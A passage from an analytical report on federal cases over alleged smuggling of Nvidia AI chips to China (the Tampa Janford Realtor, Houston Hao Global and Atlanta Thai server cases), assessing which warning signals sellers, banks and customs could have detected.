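| Jing Chen | Found customers | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ho's four ECRA counts presumably correspond to the four exports. If so, prosecutors tie Raymond to only two of them, and some of the hardware may have come from someone else. Gerut reports that Ho and others also bought from another unnamed American company. That seller could be important because, if it was honest, its knowledge of Janford would count as an outsider's warning, unlike Raymond's.

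### The 400 A100s

The first two exports sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 dates from 2020, and *US accuses four of smuggling advanced Nvidia chips to China* describes it as behind the latest generations but still able to train and run AI models. According to Brodkin, a prosecutor told a magistrate judge in California that the exported chips were Nvidia's most advanced at the time. That cannot be right for the A100s, because Nvidia was already selling the much faster H100 and H200.

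Janford's A100s were older chips and may have been second-hand, which would affect who could have noticed the sale. Nvidia responded to the charges by saying that "even small sales of older generation products on the secondary market" receive strict scrutiny. This suggests that the chips were resold, though Nvidia did not say so. If they were, Nvidia's sales records might identify only an honest first owner, and only the later sellers would have dealt with Janford or its suppliers.

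The goods went to Malaysia or Thailand before China. As in the Los Angeles cases, exports to these countries did not need a licence at the time. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators lied about the destination, used false paperwork and fake contracts, and never applied for a licence. Axelbank's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* describes the recipients in Malaysia and Thailand as other front groups. Their names and the route of each shipment are not public.

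### What a check on Janford would have found

Gregory Kehoe, the US Attorney in Tampa, asked what "a realty company from Tampa" was doing "sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand". This is a clear example of signal 2, a business that doesn't fit the order. A seller could have noticed the mismatch from the name on the purchase order alone.

Anyone can search the Florida Division of Corporations' company register online for free. It lists a company's name, filing date, addresses, registered agent and usually its managers. Florida does not require an ordinary limited liability company to state its line of business there, so the register would have shown that Janford existed and who ran it, but not what it did.

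A seller could also have checked two public sources, the state's real estate licence records and county deeds. A company that acts as a property broker in Florida must register with the state's real estate regulator. A company that buys and sells property on its own account does not need that licence, but its name should appear on deeds. A seller who found neither a licence nor a deed would have had good reason to doubt that Janford was in the property business. The search could not have proved the prosecutors' claim that Janford was never involved in a property transaction, because brokers do not normally appear on deeds and a company might have owned property in another county.

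The mismatch between Janford's name and its order for 400 A100s was enough to justify questions from the seller, even without proof that the company had done no property deals. An estate agency with hundreds of sales would have had no more use for the GPUs than one with none. The lack of deals matters mainly to the criminal case, where it supports the allegation that Janford was a front.

Some mismatches between a buyer's name and its purchases are innocent. Small companies change their trade and keep their old names, and some property companies build data centres. A program that flagged every GPU buyer with "realty" in its name would flag Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data-centre owners. Digital Realty, however, has buildings it can show. Axelbank reports that Janford's address, which he calls phony, was in an office building at a Tampa crossroads.

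Ho allegedly tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May, presumably May 2025. The new name would have made a GPU order look less odd to someone who read only the purchase order. But the Division of Corporations keeps earlier filings, so if the change had gone through, a seller who searched the register would have seen that a property company had just added AI to its name, which might have been more suspicious than the original name.

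In a routine customer check, the seller would first have asked what Janford wanted the chips for. If Janford said it would run them itself, the seller should have asked where, and whether the site had enough power and cooling. If the ten supercomputers in the third alleged export were typical eight-GPU servers, they would have needed roughly 100 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary office suite can supply. If Janford said it was buying for somebody else, the seller should have asked who would run the chips and where, and who was paying.

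The alleged fake contracts show the limits of such a check. If asked about its customer, Janford could have produced a contract naming a company in Malaysia. As with Earthmade's papers, the seller could have found out that the contract was fake only by contacting that company independently.

The check also could not have worked if the person making it was part of the scheme. Raymond's company was the natural one to ask these questions, but prosecutors allege that he supplied the chips for illegal export. The manufacturers and distributors that supplied Raymond would have seen an order from an established dealer, and could have noticed Janford only if they asked who his customer was and he answered truthfully. The other American seller had a much better chance of noticing, if it was honest and sold to Janford under Janford's own name. Nobody has said publicly whether it asked any questions.

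### The wires from China

The conspirators allegedly received more than $3.89 million by wire from China. Brodkin reports that the indictment lists nine transfers ranging from $237,248 to $1,150,000, and that two Chinese companies sent money to both Janford and the Alabama company. Janford also paid the Alabama company nearly $2 million. Prosecutors say the conspirators paid one another commissions, which the indictment calls kickbacks.

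The nearly $4 million that Axelbank reported the defendants "made" matches the money they allegedly received. Much of it went on hardware, and their profit is unknown. The total is also rather small for the goods. It would be about $9,700 per chip if it covered only the 400 A100s. Ten servers at the average price in Earthmade's order would have cost another $2.8 million, before counting the H200s. Either the buyers had not yet paid for everything, or they paid for some of it by another route.

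Janford's bank could have noticed a warning sign by comparing the company's incoming and outgoing payments, even without knowing anything about GPUs. Money from China might not have looked strange in the account of a Florida property company, because foreign buyers often purchase homes there, so the name may have provided some cover. But a buyer's money should normally go on to a property seller, a title company or a lender, and Janford sent about $2 million to an electronics distributor in Alabama. The FinCEN notice had already listed this kind of mismatch.

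The Alabama company's bank served an electronics dealer, so payments for expensive hardware were normal. The payments sent directly from China were more revealing, especially if the matching invoices named Janford as the buyer. That would make them third-party payments (signal 7), but the bank would have needed the invoices to know this. The dates of the nine transfers are not public, so it is unclear how many reached the two banks before the first chips left.

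### The two exports that failed

The third and fourth exports involved ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 separate H200s. The Justice Department says only that law enforcement "disrupted" them. It doesn't explain whether agents seized the goods at a port, stopped a delivery inside the United States or had a seller cancel an order.

The government is seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s, but its announcement does not mention the HPE supercomputers. This weakly suggests that agents had seized the H200s or at least knew where they were. The supercomputers may have gone back to the seller or never left it. Axelbank reports that the authorities recovered some of the parts, which fits either explanation.

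If each HPE machine held eight H100s, law enforcement stopped about a quarter of the chips that the group tried to send, but roughly half of the computing power. On that assumption, the two failed exports contained 130 GPUs. The licence rules measure computing power by TPP, which is about 5,000 for an A100 and about 15,800 for an H100 or H200. The 130 GPUs therefore had a combined TPP of about 2.1 million, compared with about 2 million for the 400 A100s that allegedly reached China.

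Officials must have known something about both exports before the goods were out of reach. By then the government probably also held export declarations for the A100s. If those declarations named Janford as the exporter, an analyst could have found as early as October 2024 that a property company was shipping data-centre chips to Southeast Asia. If they instead named the Alabama company, an electronics dealer, the exports would have looked ordinary, and the clearest warning sign in the case would have been missing from the government's data.

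No public evidence shows that the odd company name led agents to the later shipments. An informant, a suspicious seller, a bank's report or another investigation could also have led them there. Agents may even have known about the group during the first two exports but lacked enough evidence to act. The stopped shipments show that information available before departure was good enough to prevent diversion, but not whether it came from records that a seller or bank could check routinely or from investigative methods that only the government has.

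### Which signals were visible

The public record of the Tampa case is less detailed than that of ALX, particularly on dates. The table lists the outsiders who could have held each record.

| Signal | Janford Realtor | Outsider with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New since October 2022 | Likely new to AI hardware; founding date not in published accounts of the case | Sellers, Florida company register |
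| 2. Business does not fit the order | Yes, from the first order in its name | Any honest seller, Janford's bank, perhaps customs |
| 3. End user cannot be verified | Yes, if the contracts were false as alleged | Sellers, if they contacted the named user |
| 4. Delivery to a forwarder or trader | Likely: alleged front groups in Malaysia and Thailand | Carriers, customs |
| 5. Misleading description | Not known: the alleged lies concern the destination | Not known |
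| 6. Surge or rush | Not known | Not known |
| 7. Payer is neither buyer nor consignee | Likely, for money sent directly to Alabama | The Alabama company's bank, with the invoices |
| 8. Money from Hong Kong or mainland China | Yes: two Chinese companies | Both companies' banks |
| 9. Sums beyond known means | Likely: millions of dollars with no known property income | Janford's bank |
| 10. Goods missing or closed to inspection | Not known: no end-use check reported | Not known |

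Janford's bank was the outsider best placed to combine several of these signals, because it knew the company's name and could see both the money coming from China and where Janford sent it. A seller dealing with Janford could have noticed even earlier that a property company was buying GPUs, but might never have learned that Chinese companies were funding the purchase.

Other evidence was not visible to outsiders. Brodkin, citing Wired, reports that a prosecutor said at Li's hearing in California that investigators had text messages in which Li boasted that his father had done similar business for the Chinese Communist Party. The prosecutor's statement has not yet been tested at trial.

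### The state of the prosecutions

After the arrests, Ho and Chen were in custody in Florida, Raymond was free on bond, and Li was in custody in California awaiting a detention hearing, according to Hurtado and colleagues. The case is *US v Ho*, number 25-cr-00530, in the Middle District of Florida. Ho's lawyer declined to comment, Raymond did not respond to Fortune, and Li and Chen could not be reached.

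In May 2026, Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, still described the conduct as alleged and said the government was seeking forfeiture of the H200s. On 30 November, Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, also attributed the facts of the Tampa case to prosecutors. He counted two guilty pleas across four federal cases but didn't name the defendants. Alan Hao Hsu's plea in Houston and Willy Sun's plea agreement in New York would account for both.

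Neither article reports a plea, judgment or sentence for Ho, Raymond, Li or Chen. The Justice Department's announcement, published the day after the court unsealed the indictment, gives only the maximum penalties of 20 years for each ECRA violation, 10 for each smuggling count and 20 for each money laundering count.

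## Hao Global and the relabelled GPUs in Houston

The main buyer in the Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, has admitted his part, unlike the defendants in Los Angeles and Tampa. He and his company, Hao Global LLC, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Prosecutors announced the pleas in December 2025, along with charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty.

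The relabelling of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses around New York, the part of the case that drew most attention, is still an allegation, and Hsu's plea does not prove it. Two Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agents describe the relabelling in sworn statements, O'Neill (2025) in the *Criminal Complaint* against Gong and Fox (2025) in the *Criminal Complaint* against Yuan.

### A dormant company with $160 million of orders

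Hsu founded Hao Global in November 2014, but it did no business until October 2024, when it began buying GPUs while operating from a vacant office suite in Sugar Land, near Houston, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports.

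Its supplier was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China, drawing on court papers, reports that Hsu first ordered 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that holds up to eight GPUs and forms the core of an AI server. In January 2025 Hsu paid a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 more baseboards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s in total. In all, he agreed to buy more than 7,000 GPUs for about $160 million.

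Hao Global paid $53 million of that. It received more than $50 million in wire transfers that began in China. If it spent all of this money on GPUs, at most about $3 million (6%) of its payments came from elsewhere. Lenovo could not see where the money came from, but it could see that a company with no trading history had placed an eight-figure first order and, within three months, another five times as large. Asking for Hao Global's accounts would probably have been enough to stop the sales.

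Hao Global was almost eight years old when the first chip controls began, so a check of its founding date alone would have cleared it. It first bought AI hardware two years after the controls began, and Lenovo's sales records included the date of that purchase.

Lenovo asked who would use the GPUs. Hsu told its compliance staff that the first order was for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For the second order, he named an AI company in Thailand. He also acknowledged in writing that the products could not leave the country without the required licences.

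Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court papers suggests Lenovo took part in the scheme. But Lenovo's description fits the first order better than the second, because a Thai end user meant the goods were going abroad. Lenovo could have contacted either supposed user or sent someone to the office in Sugar Land, but it is not publicly known whether the company did so. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have done better checks.

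BIS published its eleven red flags only after Hsu had placed both of these orders, which counts in Lenovo's favour. But even without chip-specific guidance, a seller had reason to ask how an inactive company would pay for 360 baseboards.

Axios reports that Nvidia cited its strict reviews of the secondary market, as it did in the Tampa case. But Hsu's GPUs came from a major server maker.

### One shipment through Singapore, another stopped in Atlanta

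On 12 November 2024, Hsu travelled to North Carolina to inspect the first baseboards. A logistics company then took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. If the boards were full, this shipment contained 480 H100s.

Hsu's paperwork falsely described the GPUs as "Computer Servers". This was close enough to the truth that anyone reading it would have expected valuable computing hardware that might need a licence. It was a much weaker disguise than "adapters", the description used on other papers a few months later.

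Hsu and Lenovo split the second order into three parts. BIS agents stopped the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta on 24 February 2025. The shipping information was "incorrect and misclassified", according to CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. Published accounts do not explain what led the agents to this shipment.

From that day, at least one government agency knew that Hao Global was trying to export GPUs under false papers. But O'Neill alleges that 18 days later, on 14 March, Hao Global scheduled another pickup at its supplier's distribution centre, and that the goods reached a warehouse in New York the next day. BIS may not have warned Lenovo, or investigators may have let the goods move to see where they went. If nobody told Lenovo, the government had the clearest warning about Hao Global while Lenovo was still releasing GPUs to it.

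### What the banks could see

Two Chinese companies paid for the GPUs through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. In a much more direct payment on 15 January 2025, Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as the deposit on the $55.6 million order.

Lenovo received its money from Hao Global, so the buyer appeared to Lenovo to be paying its own bills. Hao Global's bank, however, could see that a company that had been inactive for ten years was receiving tens of millions of dollars from abroad and paying about the same amount to a computer supplier. The matching $1.5 million payments were a particularly simple sign of a pass-through buyer, and a bank could have found them without knowing anything about GPUs.

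The foreign payments also contradicted what Hsu had told Lenovo. If the first order had been for an American user, Asian companies would have had little reason to fund it. A Thai payer would have looked normal for the second order, but a Hong Kong logistics company would not. As with ALX, however, neither the bank nor the seller could make the comparison alone, because the bank knew who had paid and Lenovo knew what Hsu had said about the orders.

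A bank that looked up Fortune Global could have found evidence linking it to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company that specialises in data centres. The Wire China found that Fortune Global's website registration used a Shengda email address, and that a supplier's regulatory filings described Fortune Global as a Shengda subsidiary. It is not publicly known whether any bank asked about the payments or reported them.

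### The labels in the New Jersey warehouse

After the detention in Atlanta, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York City. According to O'Neill, a logistics company in China allegedly hired an American one to receive, store and forward pallets, and sent it orders that gave the pallets' number, weight and dimensions but not their contents, which such paperwork would normally include.

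When goods arrived, the Chinese company sent "engineers", supposedly to test and inspect them. O'Neill alleges that they instead covered the Nvidia names and barcodes with labels for a brand called SANDKYAN. New labels on the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan. Agents searched public sources for SANDKYAN and found no such brand or company.

Gong, who owns a technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired the engineers and directed them through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One engineer told agents he had done four or five of these jobs. He said Gong had never explained their purpose, but he suspected it "was not a good thing". On 29 April 2025, a member of the chat reported finishing 60 units. O'Neill believes these were baseboards, which would make one day's work as large as Hsu's entire first order.

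The American logistics company was the outsider best placed to see signal 5, packaging that hides the goods. Its representative had watched at least one inspection, seen that everything was marked "Nvidia" and taken photographs. The company also knew that its client was in China, that the orders did not list the contents and that every shipment went on to the same warehouse in New York. The shipping company that ran this second warehouse received the boxes already relabelled, so its staff could not see that the goods were Nvidia's.

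Some of Hsu's GPUs probably passed through this operation. O'Neill traces Hao Global's March shipment to the same American logistics company, and Ganjei listed "adapter modules" among the false descriptions in Hsu's case. But the few papers agents found in the New Jersey warehouse in May pointed to other sellers. One was an invoice to an Australian company for 100 H200s, and two were bills of lading from a retailer in Massachusetts. The relabellers therefore seem to have handled goods from more than one supply route, and Hsu's plea does not establish where all of them came from.

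### "Adapters" for Toronto and Hong Kong

From 12 March 2025 until at least 13 May, the shipping company filed export declarations for "adapter groups", "adapter modules" and "adapter boards". The destination was an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. The company stated on the declarations that no licence was required and left blank the field for the export control classification number (ECCN), the code that identifies controlled goods.

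In Los Angeles and Tampa, the alleged exporters mainly had to misstate where the goods would end up. Once GPUs were labelled "adapters", the destination mattered less. One bill of lading from March openly named a Hong Kong logistics company as the final consignee of 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group", which agents believe were GPUs. An analyst who searched the export data for advanced chips, or for their classification codes, would not have found this shipment.

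Other details on the papers were still suspicious. An air freight depot has no use of its own for adapters. The declared exporter was a company in Colorado, but its contact person worked for a technology company in Shenzhen. When agents visited the Colorado address, they found a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company, and they could find no valid bank account or business activity for it. Customs could have investigated the exporter after the first declaration in March, but it would have needed a reason to pick that declaration out of a great many for ordinary parts. O'Neill treats the blank classification field as a known tactic, but exporters of uncontrolled goods may also leave it blank, so flagging shipments on that basis alone would produce many false alarms.

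The declared value might have been a better clue. At the price Hsu paid, 23 full baseboards would cost about $4.1 million, far more than three pallets of adapters should. The complaints do not give the values on the declarations. If the exporter stated the real value, customs could have noticed the mismatch from the form alone, but if it stated a low one, somebody would have had to open a box to find it.

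### The undercover agent and the $1 million payment

On 10 May 2025, the American logistics company's representative told agents in an interview that 14 pallets were in the New Jersey warehouse and another 26 were on their way. Grunewald said that a person had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", but the informant's identity is not public.

Two days later, an undercover agent went to the warehouse and watched two engineers change the labels. One of them told him in Mandarin that this was for "export purposes", but declined to say what the export problem was. BIS removed the goods on 13 May.

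The people expecting the GPUs thought the undercover agent had stolen them. According to Fox, a man connected with the Hong Kong logistics company offered the agent $1 million to return them, provided inspectors could count them first. Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly arranged for six inspectors, at least four of them his own employees. Another member of the group asked him to make sure the inspectors did not mention China or say where the goods were going, and he replied, "Alright."

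The inspectors checked the boxes on 27 May using photographs of both the Nvidia and the SANDKYAN labels. The $1 million then went to a Houston bank account that the government had set up. Three trucks came for the GPUs the next morning, and BIS agents detained the goods again, this time openly.

Fox also quotes messages about a cover story for BIS. In one document, the writer admitted that a second Colorado company, the supposed owner of the goods, "is actually a shell company" and suggested building it a simple website. The writer also worried that BIS might obtain a Singapore company's international payment records. These messages were private, but they suggest how easily a company could remove one official red flag, the lack of an online presence, though bank records are much harder to change afterwards.

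In his messages, Yuan asked how the Hong Kong company was connected to the goods, said the reply should be "based on the facts" and warned that altered documents would look obvious. Fox takes the warning as a sign that Yuan knew his company was not the real customer. At a trial, Yuan's lawyers could argue that the same words show he was reluctant to deceive anyone.

### Eighty-five GPUs in a Virginia office

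An employee at Yuan's company who was helping the investigators told them on 28 May that a separate batch of Nvidia GPUs was in the company's office in Sterling, Virginia. According to Fox, a member of the group in China asked the employee to replace the labels, but Yuan objected to using false ones because he thought they would cause problems. The employee removed the Nvidia labels and gave them to the agents.

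The agents followed the shipment to a warehouse in New Jersey whose staff said they handled only imports from China. The pallet now had labels for "contactor controllers", and the packing slip named a company in Germany. After the agents' visit, the freight forwarder changed and the destination became Taipei. Some of the new papers still called the goods contactor controllers, while others called them "PCIE Modules", a term for a different kind of computer part. The new forwarder could have noticed the discrepancy without opening the shipment. BIS detained the shipment on 6 June and found 85 A100s worth about $663,000.

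### What agents seized and what had already left

BIS valued the goods from the first New Jersey warehouse at $30.3 million. They included 31 servers and 91 H200 baseboards holding 728 GPUs. At the average price in Hsu's second order, the 32 baseboards stopped in Atlanta were worth nearly $6 million. The Virginia batch and the $1 million payment bring the sum to about $38 million. The Justice Department puts the total at more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, which presumably includes other seizures it has not itemised.

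Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News. At roughly $22,500 per GPU, the price in Hsu's first order, that would be about 2,200 GPUs. The widely quoted $160 million is about three times the value of the chips that reached China. Most of the difference is orders that Hao Global had not paid for.

The table separates Hsu's purchases from the relabelled exports, which remain allegations.

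| Signal | Hao Global's purchases | Relabelled exports (alleged) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New since October 2022 | Yes: first purchase in October 2024, Lenovo | Not known |
| 2. Business does not fit the order | Yes: October 2024, Lenovo and Hao Global's bank | Yes: March 2025, anyone who checked the Colorado exporter |
| 3. End user cannot be verified | Yes: October 2024, Lenovo, if it contacted the named users | Yes: March 2025, customs, since the known papers named only intermediaries |
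| 4. Delivery to a forwarder or trader | Not known for the first shipment | Yes: March 2025, shipping company and customs |
| 5. Misleading description | Yes: November 2024, carrier and customs | Yes: by spring 2025, American logistics company |
| 6. Surge or rush | Yes: January 2025, Lenovo | Not known |
| 7. Payer is neither buyer nor consignee | Likely: by January 2025, Hao Global's bank with the shipping papers | Not known |
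| 8. Money from Hong Kong or mainland China | Yes: by 15 January 2025, Hao Global's bank | Not known |
| 9. Sums beyond known means | Yes: October 2024, Lenovo and Hao Global's bank | Not known |
| 10. Goods missing or closed to inspection | Not known: no end-use check reported | Not known: no end-use check reported |

### The pleas and the dispute over White House records

Hsu faces up to ten years in prison, and Hao Global faces a fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offence. Hsu agreed to cooperate, which could reduce his sentence. The court scheduled his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but no sentence is publicly known. Judges often postpone the sentencing of a cooperating defendant until the related trials are over.

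Gong faces up to 10 years in prison if convicted of conspiracy to smuggle goods, and Yuan faces up to 20 if convicted of conspiracy to violate export control law. Their trial was due to begin on 15 June 2026, but it stalled over a question raised by President Trump's statement that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. He made the statement within hours of the charges being announced.

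Lawyers for one of the two men argued that, because the government was itself permitting sales of a chip at the centre of the case, records of President Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client innocent. They also said that Trump controlled the Justice Department so tightly that prosecutors had to disclose his records as well as their own. Judge Kenneth Hoyt went further, Bloomberg Tax reports, holding that any president and the Justice Department together form the branch of government that prosecutes. He ordered prosecutors to look for any presidential policy that affected enforcement even "tangentially", and had indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused.

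Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged and that nobody had licensed these exports when the alleged conduct took place. The timing is a serious problem for the defence because the events in the complaints ended by June 2025, six months before Trump's announcement, and a later policy change does not retroactively license the exports. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staff member, told CyberScoop that the department still had to prosecute violations of the law in force at the time. The records could have mattered more if they had revealed an unpublished decision to allow such sales while the GPUs were being shipped. Even then, the false labels would be hard to explain, because an approved exporter would have no reason to label its GPUs as adapters.

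Hoyt reversed himself on 15 June. In a paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, he accepted that prosecutors had met their disclosure duties without the White House records, according to Bloomberg Law. No new trial date or verdict is publicly known.

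## The Thai server orders that the sellers stopped

In January 2025, Hsu told Lenovo that an AI company in Thailand would use his GPUs, and Lenovo went ahead with the order. A year earlier, another server maker had received a similar assurance from Tommy Shad English, an electronics distributor in Atlanta, but it asked questions and the servers never shipped. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Atlanta charged English, Matthew Kelly of New York and Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong with conspiring to commit smuggling and export control violations. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the three began planning in May 2023 to obtain AI servers and send them through Thailand to China.

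Prosecutors describe two orders, both of which failed, so the charges concern an alleged agreement rather than a completed export. No guilty plea or court finding supports the account below.

None of the three men ran a business that obviously needed AI servers. Drawing on the charging papers, CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that English's company distributed IT equipment and consumer electronics, Kelly's company advised foreign startups on entering the American market, and Zheng's company "supposedly" sold electronic fitness devices. English at least had a plausible reason to order the servers, since distributors buy for other people.

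### The order for 750 servers

In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a hardware company in California, saying he was acting for a company in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. Information Age's *Trio arrested over Nvidia AI chip smuggling plot* identifies the chip as the H100. At eight GPUs per server, the order would have included 4,800 H100s, twelve times the number of A100s in the Tampa case.

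English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" that the servers were not going to China or any other country with heightened export requirements. Exports to Thailand needed no licence at the time, so the seller had to decide for itself whether to believe him.

Prosecutors don't name the seller, but CRN concluded that it was probably Super Micro, because a purchase order in the charging papers lists a server model that Super Micro makes. The chip maker is almost certainly Nvidia. Prosecutors have not accused either company of wrongdoing in this case.

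That purchase order, dated 29 December 2023, is for only 232 servers, at a total of $61,788,560. CRN treats it as part of the deal first discussed in October, while Information Age describes it as a separate request from Zheng. The prices suggest it was a first instalment of the October deal. At about $266,000 per server, the 600 servers with controlled chips would cost about $160 million, leaving about $10 million of the original $170 million for the 150 simpler machines.

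In January 2024 English transferred more than $20 million to the server maker in part payment. That month he also emailed the company about an upcoming compliance review and asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the thread. The server maker replied on 26 January that Zheng's company was based in China. It also found it "odd" that the recipients included nobody from the Thai company, which was supposedly spending $170 million. It reminded English that American firms could not sell to businesses headquartered in China. That overstated the law, but it was roughly right for these servers.

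In early February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. Its employees voiced suspicions about the sale, CRN reports, and the server maker put the order on hold and refunded the money.

It is unclear how the chip maker tried to verify the user, or whether it would have tried without the email. CRN's account suggests that an order for these chips needed the chip maker's approval anyway. If so, the check would probably also have stopped a broker who kept Zheng's name out of the correspondence. But if the email prompted the check, the sellers were partly lucky that English had introduced them to Zheng.

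Looking up the Thai company in a register might not have been enough. Information Age reports that government agencies checked the companies named in a later tip and found that all of them were real. The Thai company may have been among them. A seller needs to know whether the named company ordered the servers and has somewhere to run them. It can learn this only by contacting the company independently or visiting the site. Even these checks can fail if the company is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, where inspectors saw dummy machines.

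### A second order under a new name

In April 2024 English went back to the same server maker on behalf of a second Thai company. He signed an End User Certification that named the Thai company as the user. The U.S. Department of Justice says he wanted 500 servers, but CRN reports that he requested 500 H100s, which would fill only about 63 servers. At the December price, 500 servers would have cost roughly $133 million, and 63 would have cost roughly $17 million.

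This deal failed too, but the published accounts don't explain who stopped it or why.

A distributor can honestly return with a different customer, and finding customers was English's business. But the server maker already had a file showing that his previous Thai customer had failed verification and that a Chinese company had appeared in the correspondence. Because the name of the supposed end user had changed, English's own name was the useful link to that file, and the server maker could find it without investigating the second Thai company.

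### What the sellers saw and what the phone showed

By the time of the April order, the sellers' records showed that a Chinese company had an unexplained role, the supposed buyer was absent from the discussion of its own purchase, the chip maker could not verify the end user, and the request had been repeated under another name. None of these signs proved a plan to send servers to China, but together they were a good reason not to ship.

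The direct evidence of a plan came much later, after border officers stopped Kelly at Newark airport on 13 February 2026, as he returned from Rome, and took his laptop and phone. In a WhatsApp group on the phone called "GPU Partnership", Kelly wrote in June 2023 that someone needed more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. He mentioned that CDW, a large American IT reseller, had a good website and published its earnings. English answered, "I fake these weeks ago."

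In July 2023 Zheng sent the group the prices of Nvidia chips in China. Tom's Hardware's *Three individuals charged with attempting to break US sanctions on AI chips* lists the chips as the A100, A800, H100 and H800. Prosecutors say the message shows that all three men knew where the servers would end up. It is reasonable evidence, but a trader might also look up Chinese prices to judge the world market.

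English's lawyers could use another of his messages to argue that Zheng and Kelly misled him. In it, he wrote that the chips were "like gold", that he could not risk his partnership with the supplier, and that he wanted it in writing that nothing illegal was going on. But the server maker had raised the problem of China with him in January 2024, and he still placed another order in April.

The clearest messages are between Kelly and Zheng and do not include English. In March 2024, about a month after the chip maker's failed check, Kelly sent Zheng a draft pitch seeking partners who could find GPU buyers or act as a "pass through partner for customers in China". Zheng told him 28 minutes later to remove every mention of China because it would attract the US government's attention. If the messages are authentic, they are strong evidence about Kelly and Zheng, but they provide little evidence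 of what English knew.

Kelly replied that he and Zheng had already told other people similar things. The published accounts don't identify those people, but anyone who received such a pitch would have known more about the alleged plan than either seller did.

The draft also described the trade as making millions of dollars in profit per order. That could refer to completed sales through other suppliers, but Kelly was trying to attract partners and had a reason to exaggerate. Prosecutors have not alleged that the three men got any servers to China.

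### One strong signal

The case shows few of the ten signals clearly, partly because no goods moved.

| Signal | English's orders for Thai companies | Outsider with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New since October 2022 | Not known | Server maker, company registers |
| 2. Business does not fit the order | Partly: January 2024, when Zheng's fitness-device company appeared | Server maker |
| 3. End user cannot be verified | Yes: January 2024 for the Chinese tie, February 2024 for the failed check | Server maker, chip maker |
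| 4. Delivery to a forwarder or trader | Not known: the Thai companies' business is not public | Server maker |
| 5. Misleading description | Does not apply: nothing shipped | None |
| 6. Surge or rush | Not known: English's earlier purchases are not public | Server maker |
| 7. Payer is neither buyer nor consignee | Possible: January 2024, if the Thai company was the buyer on the invoice | Server maker |
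| 8. Money from Hong Kong or mainland China | Not known | English's bank |
| 9. Sums beyond known means | Possible: January 2024 | English's bank, server maker |
| 10. Goods missing or closed to inspection | Does not apply: nothing shipped | None |

ALX clearly showed seven warning signs and kept buying, while this order clearly showed one and failed. A seller who counted signs to decide which order to stop would therefore have ranked the two the wrong way round. The difference was that someone tested this order's end-user claim before shipment.

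If CRN has identified the server maker correctly, the same company was selling H100s to ALX throughout these months, despite ALX's missing customer in Singapore. English may have faced closer scrutiny because of the size of the orders. English's first order was for 600 servers, while ALX's known H100 purchases would fill about 25.

The payment records are limited, and nobody has said publicly where English got the $20 million, which his bank would have been best placed to check. Information Age reports that in December 2023 a bank account connected to the scheme was used to pay for restaurant meals, a gym membership and $5,662.80 of goods at a jewellery shop. Small business owners often mix personal and company spending, so this is a weak warning sign. It would matter more if the $20 million had passed through the same account.

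### From a tip in 2024 to charges in 2026

The government heard about the alleged scheme while the first order was still open, or very soon afterwards. In late January 2024, an anonymous tipster emailed the authorities to say that English's company was trying to send export-controlled hardware to China. According to CRN, the tipster attached screenshots of emails between English, Zheng and others. When agents wrote back, the tipster, who seemed to live abroad, admitted to taking part in the scheme before leaving it.

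It is not publicly known whether either seller reported the order. The accounts based on the charging papers credit the tipster, whose admission suggests that the tip did not come from a compliance department. The sellers may have reported the order separately. Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers, but did not say that it had reported these men. Unlike banks, sellers have no general duty to report a suspicious order that they refuse.

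Prosecutors have not explained why they took more than two years to bring charges. The most likely reason is that they lacked proof of intent. In early 2024 they had a tip, some emails and a failed check, and English could have said his Thai customer had deceived him. The complaints came five weeks after officers detained Kelly's phone, which suggests the messages on it were decisive. That does not explain why the search came so late. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most such investigations take years. Investigators may also have felt less urgency because the servers had never left the seller.

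The roughly ten weeks between the tip and the April order matter more for preventing diversion than the two years do. The server maker already had its own reasons to be wary of English, which a different seller would have lacked.

### When a refused buyer tries elsewhere

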